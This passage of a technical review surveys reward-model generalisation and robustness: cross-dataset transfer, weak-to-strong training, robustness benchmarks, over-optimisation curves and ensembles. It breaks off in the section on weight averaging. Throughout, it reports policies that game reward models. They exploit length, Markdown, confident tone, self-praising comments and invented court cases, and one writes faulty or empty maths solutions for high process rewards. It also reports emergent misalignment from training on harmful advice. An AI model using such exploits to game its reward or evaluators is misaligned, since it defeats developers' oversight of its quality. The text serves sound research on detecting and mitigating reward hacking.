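A developer who downloads a reward model also depends on preferences that other people collected for other purposes. Le and colleagues tested this with six datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They always trained and tested reward models on datasets from the same group.

The datasets differ widely in answer length and in how preferences are defined. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Anthropic's labels are simple human choices between two answers, while HelpSteer3 has graded preferences from several annotators. UltraFeedback derives its preferences from GPT-4 ratings on several attributes. Among the harmlessness sets, PKU-SafeRLHF contrasts safer with less safe answers, and RAIL uses several responsible-AI criteria.

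The appendix gives the raw accuracies. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on each dataset's original labels:

| Training dataset | Own test set | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | Anthropic Helpful 61.0%, UltraFeedback 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | HelpSteer3 67.8%, UltraFeedback 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 77.3% | HelpSteer3 71.3%, Anthropic Helpful 64.7% |
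| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | PKU-SafeRLHF 92.6%, RAIL 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 89.3% | Anthropic Harmless 64.9%, RAIL 81.2% |
| RAIL | 91.1% | Anthropic Harmless 70.2%, PKU-SafeRLHF 96.5% |

Some test sets are easier than others, so a fair test compares each reward model with one trained on the target dataset. On Anthropic Helpful, the model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 11.7 points lower than the one trained on Anthropic Helpful. Across all transfers and both of Le and colleagues' model families, the average shortfall is 5.2 points. Their accuracies imply an average shortfall of about 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness.

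The harmlessness average is low partly because of an odd result on PKU-SafeRLHF. Models trained on either of the other two datasets beat models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF by 3 to 7 points on its own test data, even though RAIL is less than a third the size of PKU-SafeRLHF. Unfamiliar data is therefore not always harder, and label quality may matter as much as how closely the training data matches the test data.

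Disagreement between annotators could produce shortfalls of this size without any failure to generalise. Suppose a reward model predicts the HelpSteer3 annotators' preferences on Anthropic Helpful pairs with the same 79.3% accuracy as on its own test set. If the two groups of annotators would disagree on 31% of those pairs, and the model's errors are unrelated to the disagreements, its measured accuracy would be $0.793 \times 0.69 + 0.207 \times 0.31 = 0.61$, the value in the table. A model that had learned only the style of HelpSteer3 answers could also score 61%. Telling the two apart would require one group of annotators to label the other group's pairs, which Le and colleagues did not have them do.

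### When weak labels train a strong model

Le and colleagues mainly study weak-to-strong training, in which a small model supplies the labels for a larger one. Researchers use it as a stand-in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Le and colleagues split each training set in half and trained a small teacher, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on the original labels of the first half. The teacher then labelled the second half with probabilities, which they used to train an 8-billion-parameter student.

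Earlier work usually reported the share of the gap between the teacher and a strong model trained on original labels that the student closes. This ratio becomes meaningless when the gap is small. One student in the study scored 1,537.5% because it gained 1.23 points where the gap was only 0.08. Le and colleagues therefore use plain differences in accuracy. With $A_m(S,T)$ for the accuracy on dataset $T$ of a student trained on dataset $S$, and $A_w(S,T)$ for its teacher's, they define

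$$\text{WRG} = A_m(S,S) - A_w(S,S), \qquad \text{AOG} = A_m(S,T) - A_w(S,T)$$

$$\text{NTS} = \text{AOG} - \max(0,\,-\text{WRG})$$

The weak-to-strong raw gain (WRG) is the student's lead over its teacher on familiar data, and the absolute OOD gain (AOG) is its lead on another dataset. The net transfer score (NTS) is the AOG minus any amount by which the student trails its teacher on familiar data. In a method called SEAM, the strong model writes rationales and the weak one chooses the label. One Llama student trained with SEAM on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but trailed it by 15.67 on HelpSteer3, so its NTS is -5.72 despite its positive AOG.

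In several cases, a student improved on the dataset it was trained on but not on another. A Llama student trained directly on its teacher's labels for Anthropic Harmless gained 3.09 points on that dataset and 1.97 on PKU-SafeRLHF, but nothing on RAIL. The student with the 1,537.5% score, a Qwen model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with an extra term that rewards confident predictions, lost 0.39 points on Anthropic Harmless.

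These failures are unusual. Students trained directly on the teacher's labels beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 transfers, by an average of 2.4 points on other datasets and 1.2 on their own datasets. This is partly because the teachers transferred so badly. The Llama teacher trained on HelpSteer3 scored 53.0% on Anthropic Helpful, barely better than guessing, so a student could beat it and still be inaccurate.

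### Keeping the network close to its starting point

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset overwrites general features, which the language model acquired in pretraining, with features specific to that dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the original network and penalises the student for moving away from it. For an answer of $n$ tokens and hidden states of $d$ numbers, the penalty is

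$$D(x,y) = \frac{1}{nd}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big\|h_t(x,y) - h_t^{\text{ref}}(x,y)\big\|_2^2$$

where $h_t$ is the student's last-layer hidden state at token $t$ of the answer and $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy's. Training adds this quantity for both answers in a pair, multiplied by a coefficient of 0.0001, to the ordinary preference loss. The frozen copy lengthens training by about 14%, and the developer can then discard it. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) pursues a similar aim by training the reward model to generate text as well.

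ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other training methods: 10 of 12 on WRG, 13 of 24 on AOG and 18 of 24 on NTS. NTS deducts from AOG when a student falls below its teacher on familiar data. ANCHOR students never did, so their AOG and NTS are always identical, and many of ANCHOR's extra wins on NTS come from deductions to the other methods' scores. On plain accuracy in the appendix, which differs from the main results in a few entries, ANCHOR leads in 11 of the 24 transfers. It is therefore the most balanced of the four methods, but not consistently the best on unfamiliar data.

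The average improvement is also modest. Students trained directly on weak labels were 6.37 points behind a strong model trained on the target dataset's own labels, and ANCHOR reduced this gap to 5.45. A strong model trained on the source dataset's original labels was still 5.22 points behind, so ANCHOR removed most of the loss caused by weak labels but almost none of the loss caused by changing datasets.

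Le and colleagues checked whether training less would have done as well as ANCHOR. With Llama and HelpSteer3, ANCHOR beat the teacher by 8.19 points on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 3.80 for early stopping and 4.16 for penalising changes in the network's weights. On UltraFeedback, the weight penalty did better than ANCHOR, 9.03 to 7.93. They tried only three strengths of ANCHOR's penalty and the weakest worked best, so an even weaker one might work better.

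The clearest failure came from Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful pairs. The ANCHOR student's accuracy was 56.8%, 2.61 points below its teacher's. Strengthening the penalty or moving it to the middle layers lowered accuracy further.

Conflicting preferences between the datasets are at least as plausible an explanation for this result as damaged features, because on the same transfer, the models that learned one dataset best did worst on the other. Preserving the original features cannot resolve such a conflict. A strong Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels beat the small teacher by 3.5 points on HelpSteer3, but it also fell below the teacher on Anthropic Helpful, scoring 58.4% against 59.4%. The SEAM student scored lowest on HelpSteer3, at 64.2%, and highest on Anthropic Helpful, at 67.6%.

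### A harmful preference that transfers too well

In the experiments so far, a useful preference failed to carry over to new data, but a bad preference can spread well beyond its training data. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, further trained two strong open 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Llama 3.1 and the other on Qwen3, on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice. In every pair, the answer labelled as preferred was plausible but harmful. One such answer told the parent of a two-year-old who had just had a first seizure that urgent care was usually unnecessary.

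They tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight fields of advice, written by a different language model so that the reward models could not rely on the first language model's style. Before the extra training, neither model preferred the harmful answer in any pair. After training on medical advice alone, the Llama model preferred harmful answers in 86.0% of pairs from the seven other fields. After training on financial advice, it did so in 97.3%. Transfer was weakest from medical to relationship advice, at 55%.

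This is a form of emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data produces harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. Researchers had already found it in language models. When Puri and Prakash trained the underlying Llama model itself on the same pairs, its preference for harmful answers rose from 25% to at most 71%, so the reward model was more vulnerable.

The damage barely showed on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. The Llama model lost about 5 points overall and 7 to 11 on the safety questions. Its overall score was still higher than the untouched Qwen model's, so a developer choosing between the two by that score would have picked the corrupted model.

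As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the same reward models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. The Llama model then preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of the test pairs, up from zero. The politer training answers were also longer and more heavily hedged, and the harmful test answers contained more hedging than the sound ones, so the increase may reflect a preference for hedging rather than for harmful advice. The control still shows that narrow training alone does not reverse the preference for sound advice.

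The lengths of the hidden states hardly changed. The angle between the states for sound and harmful answers shrank from 27.6 degrees to about 4, both in the harmful runs and in the politeness control. Only in the harmful runs did the states for harmful answers end up closer to the weight vector than those for sound answers, by 1.0 to 1.4 degrees. Dispersion of lengths therefore cannot explain this failure, although Hong and colleagues consider it the main cause of poor generalisation.

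The reversal spread mainly to bad advice given in a confident tone, not to every kind of harm. On eight open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored, the Llama model preferred harmful answers in 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training. The evidence is also limited because both reward models come from one laboratory and most configurations were run only once.

### What accuracy leaves out

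Accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher, but the effect on a policy also depends on the size of the lead. Puri and Prakash's politeness control left the Llama model 90.5% accurate on the advice pairs but shrank the sound answer's average lead from 37 points to 3. Under the exact solution to the PPO objective with $\lambda = 10$, a 37-point lead multiplies the odds of the sound answer against the harmful one by about 40, and a 3-point lead multiplies them by 1.35. If a developer kept the same penalty and didn't rescale the scores, training would barely shift the policy towards sound advice.

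Accuracy on fixed pairs also doesn't test the search for the highest-scoring answer. Le and colleagues tested a mild form of that search, with a KL of at most 0.64, by having their Llama students pick the best of four existing UltraFeedback answers. A student trained on HelpSteer3 without ANCHOR ordered 69.6% of pairs correctly but picked the best answer only 45.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. ANCHOR raised these to 72.1% and 48.9%.

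Hong and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against reward models with and without BSR, using RLOO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm. With the plain BT reward model, the gold score stopped improving in the second half of training although the proxy reward kept rising. With BSR, the gold score kept improving. In a second run, with 8-billion-parameter reward models, they had GPT-4 judge the answers and corrected for its preference for longer ones. The policy's win rate was slightly higher with BSR (9.0%) than without (8.4%), and its answers were 39% shorter. The two reward models in this run had almost the same overall accuracy on RM-Bench, 70.2% and 70.1%.

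## Tests on rewritten and deliberately flawed answers

Researchers can test what a reward model's scores depend on by rewriting a single answer. If they keep the facts and change only the length, any change in the score is due to length. If they keep the length and tone but insert a mistake, the score should fall. Accuracy on a second preference dataset cannot isolate these effects, because two datasets differ in many ways at once.

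### Length and formatting

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) combines both kinds of change. Its 1,327 prompts cover chat, code, maths and safety, and each has a right and a wrong answer. Older benchmarks often paired a strong language model's answer with a weak one's, so a reward model could succeed by recognising the stronger model's writing. For chat, code and maths, RM-Bench takes both answers from GPT-4o.

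On a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, an open reward model gave 4.48 to an answer that correctly named quantum superposition and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in its place. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

GPT-4o also rewrote every answer so that it existed in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, in three levels of difficulty:

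| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Right answer detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Right answer detailed, with Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that a reward model relying on length or Markdown does well on easy pairs and badly on hard ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward, then one of the strongest open reward models, averaged 70.1% but scored only 46.6% on hard pairs, worse than guessing. The multi-attribute model Nemotron-340B-Reward averaged 69.5%. The gap between easy and hard accuracy roughly measures how much a model relies on style. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the gap was 41 points for the plain BT model and 26 with their strongest penalty.

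A reward model can also score low on hard pairs because it doesn't detect the mistake and so ranks the answers by style. This probably matters in code, where the longest version of a wrong answer is only about 30% longer than the concise right one, compared with twelve times as long in chat. Yet an updated version of the Skywork model scored about 33% on hard pairs in both domains. It scored 98% on harmful requests, where the right answer is a refusal.

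Normal pairs help separate the two causes, though they don't completely remove differences in length. In chat, the detailed wrong answers are about 16% longer than the detailed right ones.

### Rewording

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model still ranks two answers in the same order after edits to both answers or to the prompt. It applies 28 kinds of edit to pairs from RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues' benchmark, and covers ten leading models. Seven output a score, and three are language models that read both answers and name the better one.

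Nine of the edits follow fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or a meaningless phrase, and do not change the meaning. Ten imitate everyday noise, including paraphrases, translation into Spanish and back, speech transcription and typing errors, and can change the meaning slightly. The other nine target code, maths and safety. Some, such as renaming a program's variables, preserve the meaning. Others, such as prompts that urge a language model to ignore its safety rules, change the meaning but should not change which answer is better.

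These are some of the results for the updated 8-billion-parameter Skywork model:

| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around prompt and answers | 91% | 92% |
| Random wrong letters in 30% of words | 91% | 85% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91% | 75% |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Maths answers exchange their formats | 95% | 73% |
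| Comments disparage both programs | 93% | 93% |
| Comments disparage the correct program and praise the wrong one | 93% | 22% |
| Each answer also contains the other's program, which never runs | 93% | 15% |

Comments that disparaged both programs had no effect, so the extra text alone did no harm. When the comments favored the incorrect program, the model usually gave it the higher score, so an answer's claims about its own quality influenced the score. Eight of the ten models fell below 50% on this edit. In the last row, only the first program in each answer runs, but the model usually gave the higher score to the answer that ended with the correct program.

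RewardBench's correct maths answers always put the result in a LaTeX box, and its wrong ones put it under a Markdown heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, maths accuracy fell by more than 20 points, so part of the original 95% accuracy came from recognising the format.

Rewording also changed which reward model was best. Of the seven models that output scores, the one that was most accurate before editing lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits. Some edits barely changed the ranking of the answers but greatly changed their scores, and PPO depends on the scores themselves.

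### Confident tone and missing substance

RewardHackBench, which Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *HARVE*, keeps style roughly constant and varies the flaw. It contains 1,203 pairs of a sound answer and a "hacked" one, covering 13 kinds of flaw. For 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and sound answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each sound answer to include one specific flaw while preserving its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The hacked versions have 1% more words on average. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an older test of whether a judge can tell which answer follows the instructions.

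Eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, preferred the sound answer in 68% to 84% of the 967 test pairs. Results varied far more by type of flaw. The table gives the five patterns with the lowest averages over the eight models, followed by two others for comparison:

| Flaw in the hacked answer | Average | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops caveats such as "likely" or "generally" | 60% | 21% | 77% |
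| Omits one element of a legal test | 62% | 46% | 79% |
| Reads well but does not follow the instruction | 66% | 43% | 87% |
| Answers a similar but different prompt | 67% | 45% | 90% |
| Follows an altered version of the instruction | 68% | 43% | 96% |
| Cites invented court cases | 77% | 34% | 98% |
| Reverses the burden of proof | 97% | 87% | 100% |

The answers without caveats are the clearest evidence that a confident tone raises scores, because they are as long as the sound answers and so length can't explain the difference. One model with 3 billion parameters scored the sound answer higher in only 15 of 70 pairs comparing the two. The reward models also penalised false statements much more reliably than omissions. They nearly always penalised an answer that put the burden of proof on the wrong party, but often failed to penalise one that left out part of the legal test.

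Model size explains little of the variation in scores. On invented cases, a model with 1.8 billion parameters scored 94% and one with 3 billion scored 44%. Each legal pattern has only about 70 test pairs, so differences of a few points mean little. GPT-5-mini wrote the final version of every hacked legal answer but not of the sound ones, so a model's preference for one writer's style could raise or lower its score.

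### Repairing the weaknesses

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. If $s$ is the human rating of answer $y$ and $\tilde{y}$ is a paraphrase written by a language model, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r(x,y)-s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y))^2\right]$$

with $\alpha = 10$. For an answer rated 4, suppose the model predicts 3.8 for the original and 3.3 for the paraphrase. The rating error contributes 0.04 to the loss and the inconsistency contributes 2.5, so training mainly closes the gap between the two versions.

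They trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset with ratings on five attributes, and combined the five predictions with fixed weights. Their standard model, trained without the second term, is an ordinary multi-attribute reward model, and it still lost 9 to 21 points under the edits. The attribute ratings didn't prevent the drop, but we can't tell whether they reduced it without a BT model trained on the same answers.

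| RewardBench category | Standard: original pairs | Standard: edited pairs | Consistent: original pairs | Consistent: edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the loss of accuracy on Chat Hard after editing fell by about half with the consistent model. More than half of that improvement comes from the model's lower starting accuracy on the original pairs. On safety, the model is less accurate both before and after editing, but in the other three categories its accuracy on edited pairs rose by 3 to 4 points. Wu and colleagues argue that overfitting inflates accuracy on the original pairs, and the results with exchanged maths formats support this.

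Training on paraphrases also helped with very different edits. On Chat Hard, the loss from paraphrasing hardly changed (6.6 to 6.4 points), while the average loss from all other edits fell from 17.1 to 8.9. This suggests that the extra term makes scores less sensitive to changes in general, rather than teaching the model to recognize paraphrases.

The consistent model was also more useful for selecting answers. Wu and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt (a KL of about 3.2 by the usual formula) and had a language model compare the answers each reward model selected. In their best setting, the consistent model's choice won 59% of the time. To rule out a bias towards long answers, they repeated the comparison on 100 to 250 pairs of nearly equal length. The win rates for best-of-64 were 58% and 57%. When they trained a policy on the selected answers, the win rate was 52%, too close to 50%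 to mean much in a sample that small.

HARVE, Liu, Bo and colleagues' remedy, needs no training. It changes only the reward head, the weight vector $w$ that turns the final hidden state $h$ into the score $w^\top h$. For each of the three or four legal patterns on which a reward model does worst, they take the training pairs in which it preferred the hacked answer. They subtract the sound answer's hidden state from the hacked one's, average the differences and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction $v_k$ for pattern $k$. A standard matrix decomposition then finds perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix $U$, that span all these directions, and the edit is

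$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w, \qquad P = UU^\top$$

The matrix $P$ keeps the part of a vector that lies along the hacking directions and discards the rest. It therefore leaves each $v_k$ unchanged, and it follows that

$$w_{\text{new}}^\top v_k = (1-\alpha)\,w^\top v_k$$

If the hacked answers in those training pairs led by 4 points on average, $\alpha = 1$ would reduce the average lead to zero, and $\alpha = 1.25$ would put the sound answers ahead by an average of 1 point. Liu, Bo and colleagues chose values from 1.1 to 2.5 for the eight models, so HARVE penalises the hacking directions instead of ignoring them.

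On the targeted patterns, average accuracy rose from 62% to 86%, compared with 70% for the better of two fine-tuning methods that used the same hacked pairs. (The paper's text gives the gain as 21.1 points, but the figures for the individual models give 24.) On the remaining patterns, five models improved and three got worse, by at most 1.9 points. The size of the gain is surprising because some directions came from only three pairs.

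Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose by 5.3 points on average, but much of this came from one model that gained 20.7 points, and some scores fell. The 3-billion-parameter model that had favoured answers without caveats rose from 32% to 64% on hard chat pairs but fell from 36% to 29% on hard maths pairs. Liu, Bo and colleagues took RM-Bench results into account when they chose $\alpha$, so the benchmark is not a fully independent check. They tested only the hard pairs, so they would have missed a drop in accuracy on easy pairs like the one that Hong and colleagues' penalty caused.

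They also tested whether the hacking directions only captured a preference for longer, more elaborate text. They estimated a style direction by comparing the longest and shortest sound answers, then removed only that direction from the reward head. Accuracy on the targeted patterns fell by 0.8 points on average, whereas removing the full hacking directions raised it by 16.7 points.

Both remedies require someone to choose the edits or flaws in advance. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that uses the reward model itself to find its failures. It looks for low-scoring answers from a policy that writes the preferred kind of answer, and for high-scoring answers from a policy trained on reversed preferences to write the rejected kind. Pathmanathan and Huang keep the answers that reverse the reward model's ranking, add them to the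 training data with the correct labels and train a new reward model from scratch. They searched from 5% of the original pairs, and the training set grew by about 10%.

The new reward model was more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspelling, though slightly less so to capitalised words. It also did better on average than a model trained with RRM, a method that enlarges the training set eightfold. Accuracy on unedited pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Both drops are within sampling error for 512 test pairs. Answers from best-of-16, PPO and a third training method were as harmless as before or slightly more so.

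These robustness tests edit only the preferred answer and count a failure when its score drops below the rejected answer's. In one example, the original reward model lowered an answer's score from 4.6 to -15.4 after a language model padded the answer into one very long sentence. Many readers would also mark that answer down, so some of the added robustness may be tolerance of bad writing. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that the search does not show why the failures happen and cannot find all of them.

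### Whether optimisation finds the same errors

A policy can exploit a reward model only through changes that raise the score of a worse answer. RM-Bench's hard pairs and RewardHackBench test for such changes. Most of the edits in reWordBench don't, because they alter both answers to test whether the reward model still ranks them the same way. A reward model that ranks misspelled answers almost at random is unreliable, but training won't push a policy to misspell words unless misspelling raises the score.

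The starting policy must also make the change often enough for optimisation to find it. Suppose it writes a look-alike letter once in a million letters. A policy that always put ten of them in fixed places would have a KL of about 138, far above the 5 of best-of-405. By contrast, if the starting policy omits caveats in one answer out of ten, always omitting them requires a KL of only 2.3, and 81% of sets of 16 samples contain at least one such answer. Length, formatting, confident tone and omissions all vary in ordinary answers, so mild optimisation can exploit them.

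Reports from optimisation fit this pattern. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a best-of-n experiment in which a long answer with several steps of mathematical reasoning outscored 99.8% of the answers, although its result was wrong and it ignored the required format. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), optimised policies can become repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated. Liu, Yao and colleagues found that RM-Bench scores correlate with policy quality, which helps a developer choose between reward models but doesn't identify which errors a policy will exploit. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) warn that reward-model evaluations may not correspond to alignment performance, partly because their data cover a limited range.

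Training a policy against a reward model can also reveal weaknesses that editing answers does not. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. Rewording or padding a solution changed its score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases, so these models appeared to have overcome the usual preference for length and style. Tiwari and colleagues then trained a policy on competition problems using only such scores. The reward rose above 0.9 while fewer than 4% of the answers were correct, and they attribute about 43% of the gain in reward to style.

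The policy learned to exploit different reward models in different ways. With one it wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning, and with another it avoided mistakes by writing very little of substance. The second result was partly foreseeable from an earlier test, in which that reward model also gave high scores to solutions to a different question. Rewording finished solutions could not have revealed the problem, because rewording keeps all the content. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and the problems were very hard, so exploiting the reward model was probably much easier for it than learning to solve them.

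## Over-optimisation experiments, and the data on which mitigations were tested

Most experiments that optimise a policy against a reward model follow the gold-model design that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022. Researchers have since used it to test many remedies for reward hacking. How well their results apply to unfamiliar data depends on where the prompts and the judge came from.

### The fitted curves

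Gao and colleagues wanted to predict how far a developer can safely optimise. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two simple formulas fit the gold score's gain over the starting policy, one for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning (RL) with PPO:

$$R_{BoN}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{BoN} - \beta_{BoN}\, d), \qquad R_{RL}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{RL} - \beta_{RL} \log d)$$

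The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial gain, and $\beta$ describes the loss that builds up with distance. If $\alpha_{BoN} = 1$ and $\beta_{BoN} = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at $d = 2$, a KL of 4, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. Halving $\beta_{BoN}$ doubles the height of the peak and moves it to a KL of 16, which takes about 24 million samples. No developer would sample that many answers, so over-optimisation by best-of-n would no longer be a practical concern.

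Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 samples per prompt (a KL of about 6). It still predicted the gold score in a new run with 60,000 samples (a KL of about 10). The RL formula is less reliable near the start of training, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is the only one of the two scores that developers can see outside such experiments.

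Larger reward models gave better gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. For RL, the same value of $\alpha$ fitted every size, so a larger reward model mainly weakened the later decline. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Four times as much new data improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same data four times did not improve it.

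A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL and had nearly equal gaps between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy started from better answers and gained less.

RL used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. The same KL therefore means different amounts of optimisation under the two methods, and a safe limit for one doesn't apply to the other. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, and RL reached the higher peak.

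Gao and colleagues found that penalising KL during RL did not measurably improve the gold score at any given KL. The penalty acted like early stopping, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a penalty greatly improved the final policy. The two findings are compatible, because Laidlaw and colleagues' unpenalised run went far past its best point, and stopping it early might have helped as much.

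Gao and colleagues also considered whether random noise in the proxy could explain the curves. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects equally for quality and noise, so the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy score and never falls. The measured fall therefore needs another cause, such as errors that grow as answers become less like the training data.

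### Ensembles of reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, a policy will find it harder to fool all of them at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data. The five differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Coste and colleagues compared three aggregation rules: the mean of the five scores, the lowest score (worst-case optimisation), and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement (uncertainty-weighted optimisation):

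$$R_{UWO} = \bar{R} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i - \bar{R})^2$$

where $k$ is the number of reward models and $\bar{R}$ their mean score. Suppose four models give a bad answer 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give a sound answer 1.8. The mean prefers the bad answer, 2 to 1.8. The lowest score prefers the sound one, 1.8 to 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the disagreement penalty lowers the bad answer to 0, so this rule also picks the sound one.

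Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, reward models that mostly had 44 million, and a gold model with 7 billion that supplied the labels. In half of the experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4. The two conservative rules for combining the ensemble's scores showed no over-optimisation, but taking the mean did lead to it when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

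Under PPO, the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation, and they eliminated it when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that its final gold score fell. The benefit persisted with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, almost as large as the policy.

An ensemble of five needs five times the computation for every score. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces that computation by attaching three output layers, or heads, to one shared network. The experiment used a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model and 15 passes of PPO through the data. The gold score of an ordinary run rose and then fell, and the three-headed model largely prevented the fall. However, heads that share a network also share most of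 its mistakes. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensemble members that each had their own small set of added weights inside the network resisted reward hacking better than separate heads did.

### When every member makes the same mistake

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each copy for each task. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, in groups of five that shared the same pretraining.

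The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on held-out data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reward models also gave much lower scores to answers that another had selected, especially when the two had different pretraining. RL increased the disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification because the preference data determine how a reward model ranks familiar answers, but not how it ranks the answers that optimisation produces.

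This result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust. Gao and colleagues mostly averaged over several training runs, and policies optimised against two different reward models can lose the same amount of quality but give different bad answers.

Ensembles are useful because their members disagree, and members with different pretraining disagree more. Eisenstein and colleagues had a larger reward model, trained on the same human comparisons, judge best-of-n summaries against those of the starting policy. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average. Those chosen by an ensemble won 87.3% of the time when its members shared their pretraining and 90% when they were pretrained separately. Under RL, reward hacking was most common with single models and least common with separately pretrained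 ensembles. The rule for combining scores mattered little. Taking the mean was usually the best or close to it, while taking the lowest score did worse overall than the other rules, unlike in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

Because the Bradley-Terry loss determines only score differences, Eisenstein and colleagues had to bring the reward models' scores to a common level before combining them. If one model scores two answers 1 and 3 and another scores them 11 and 9, taking the lowest score for each answer always selects the first model's score, so the second model's preference has no effect. They added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two answers' scores, much like the batch-wise penalty Hong and colleagues later used.

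Even ensembles of separately pretrained reward models did not prevent some forms of reward hacking. In a task that rewarded helpful replies, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected training answers were lists. After RL against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they shared with the post, although the training data favoured length and copying only slightly. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded factual consistency in news summaries, the policy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, because a summary with fewer claims has fewer possible errors.

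The members of an ensemble disagree about borderline answers, but they can extrapolate in the same direction on answers unlike any in the training data. If all five have learned that a longer summary is slightly better, all five will give a very long one a high score, and a penalty for disagreement won't lower it. It is less clear that this explains the spread of lists, because only three of the five single-model policies adopted them. The ensemble in that comparison also used the mean score, so a more conservative rule might have prevented the spread.

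Coste and colleagues' results may look so much better partly because their gold model shared some of the proxies' flaws, which would have hidden this kind of reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar effect in their own experiments, where they judged outputs with both the larger reward model and PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data. PaLM 2's evaluations showed more reward hacking under RL, with win rates that fell as KL increased.

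### Averaging weights

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, combine reward models without the cost of running several. They train $M$ reward models from the same pretrained network, varying the learning rate, the order of the data and a few other settings, and then average the weights themselves:

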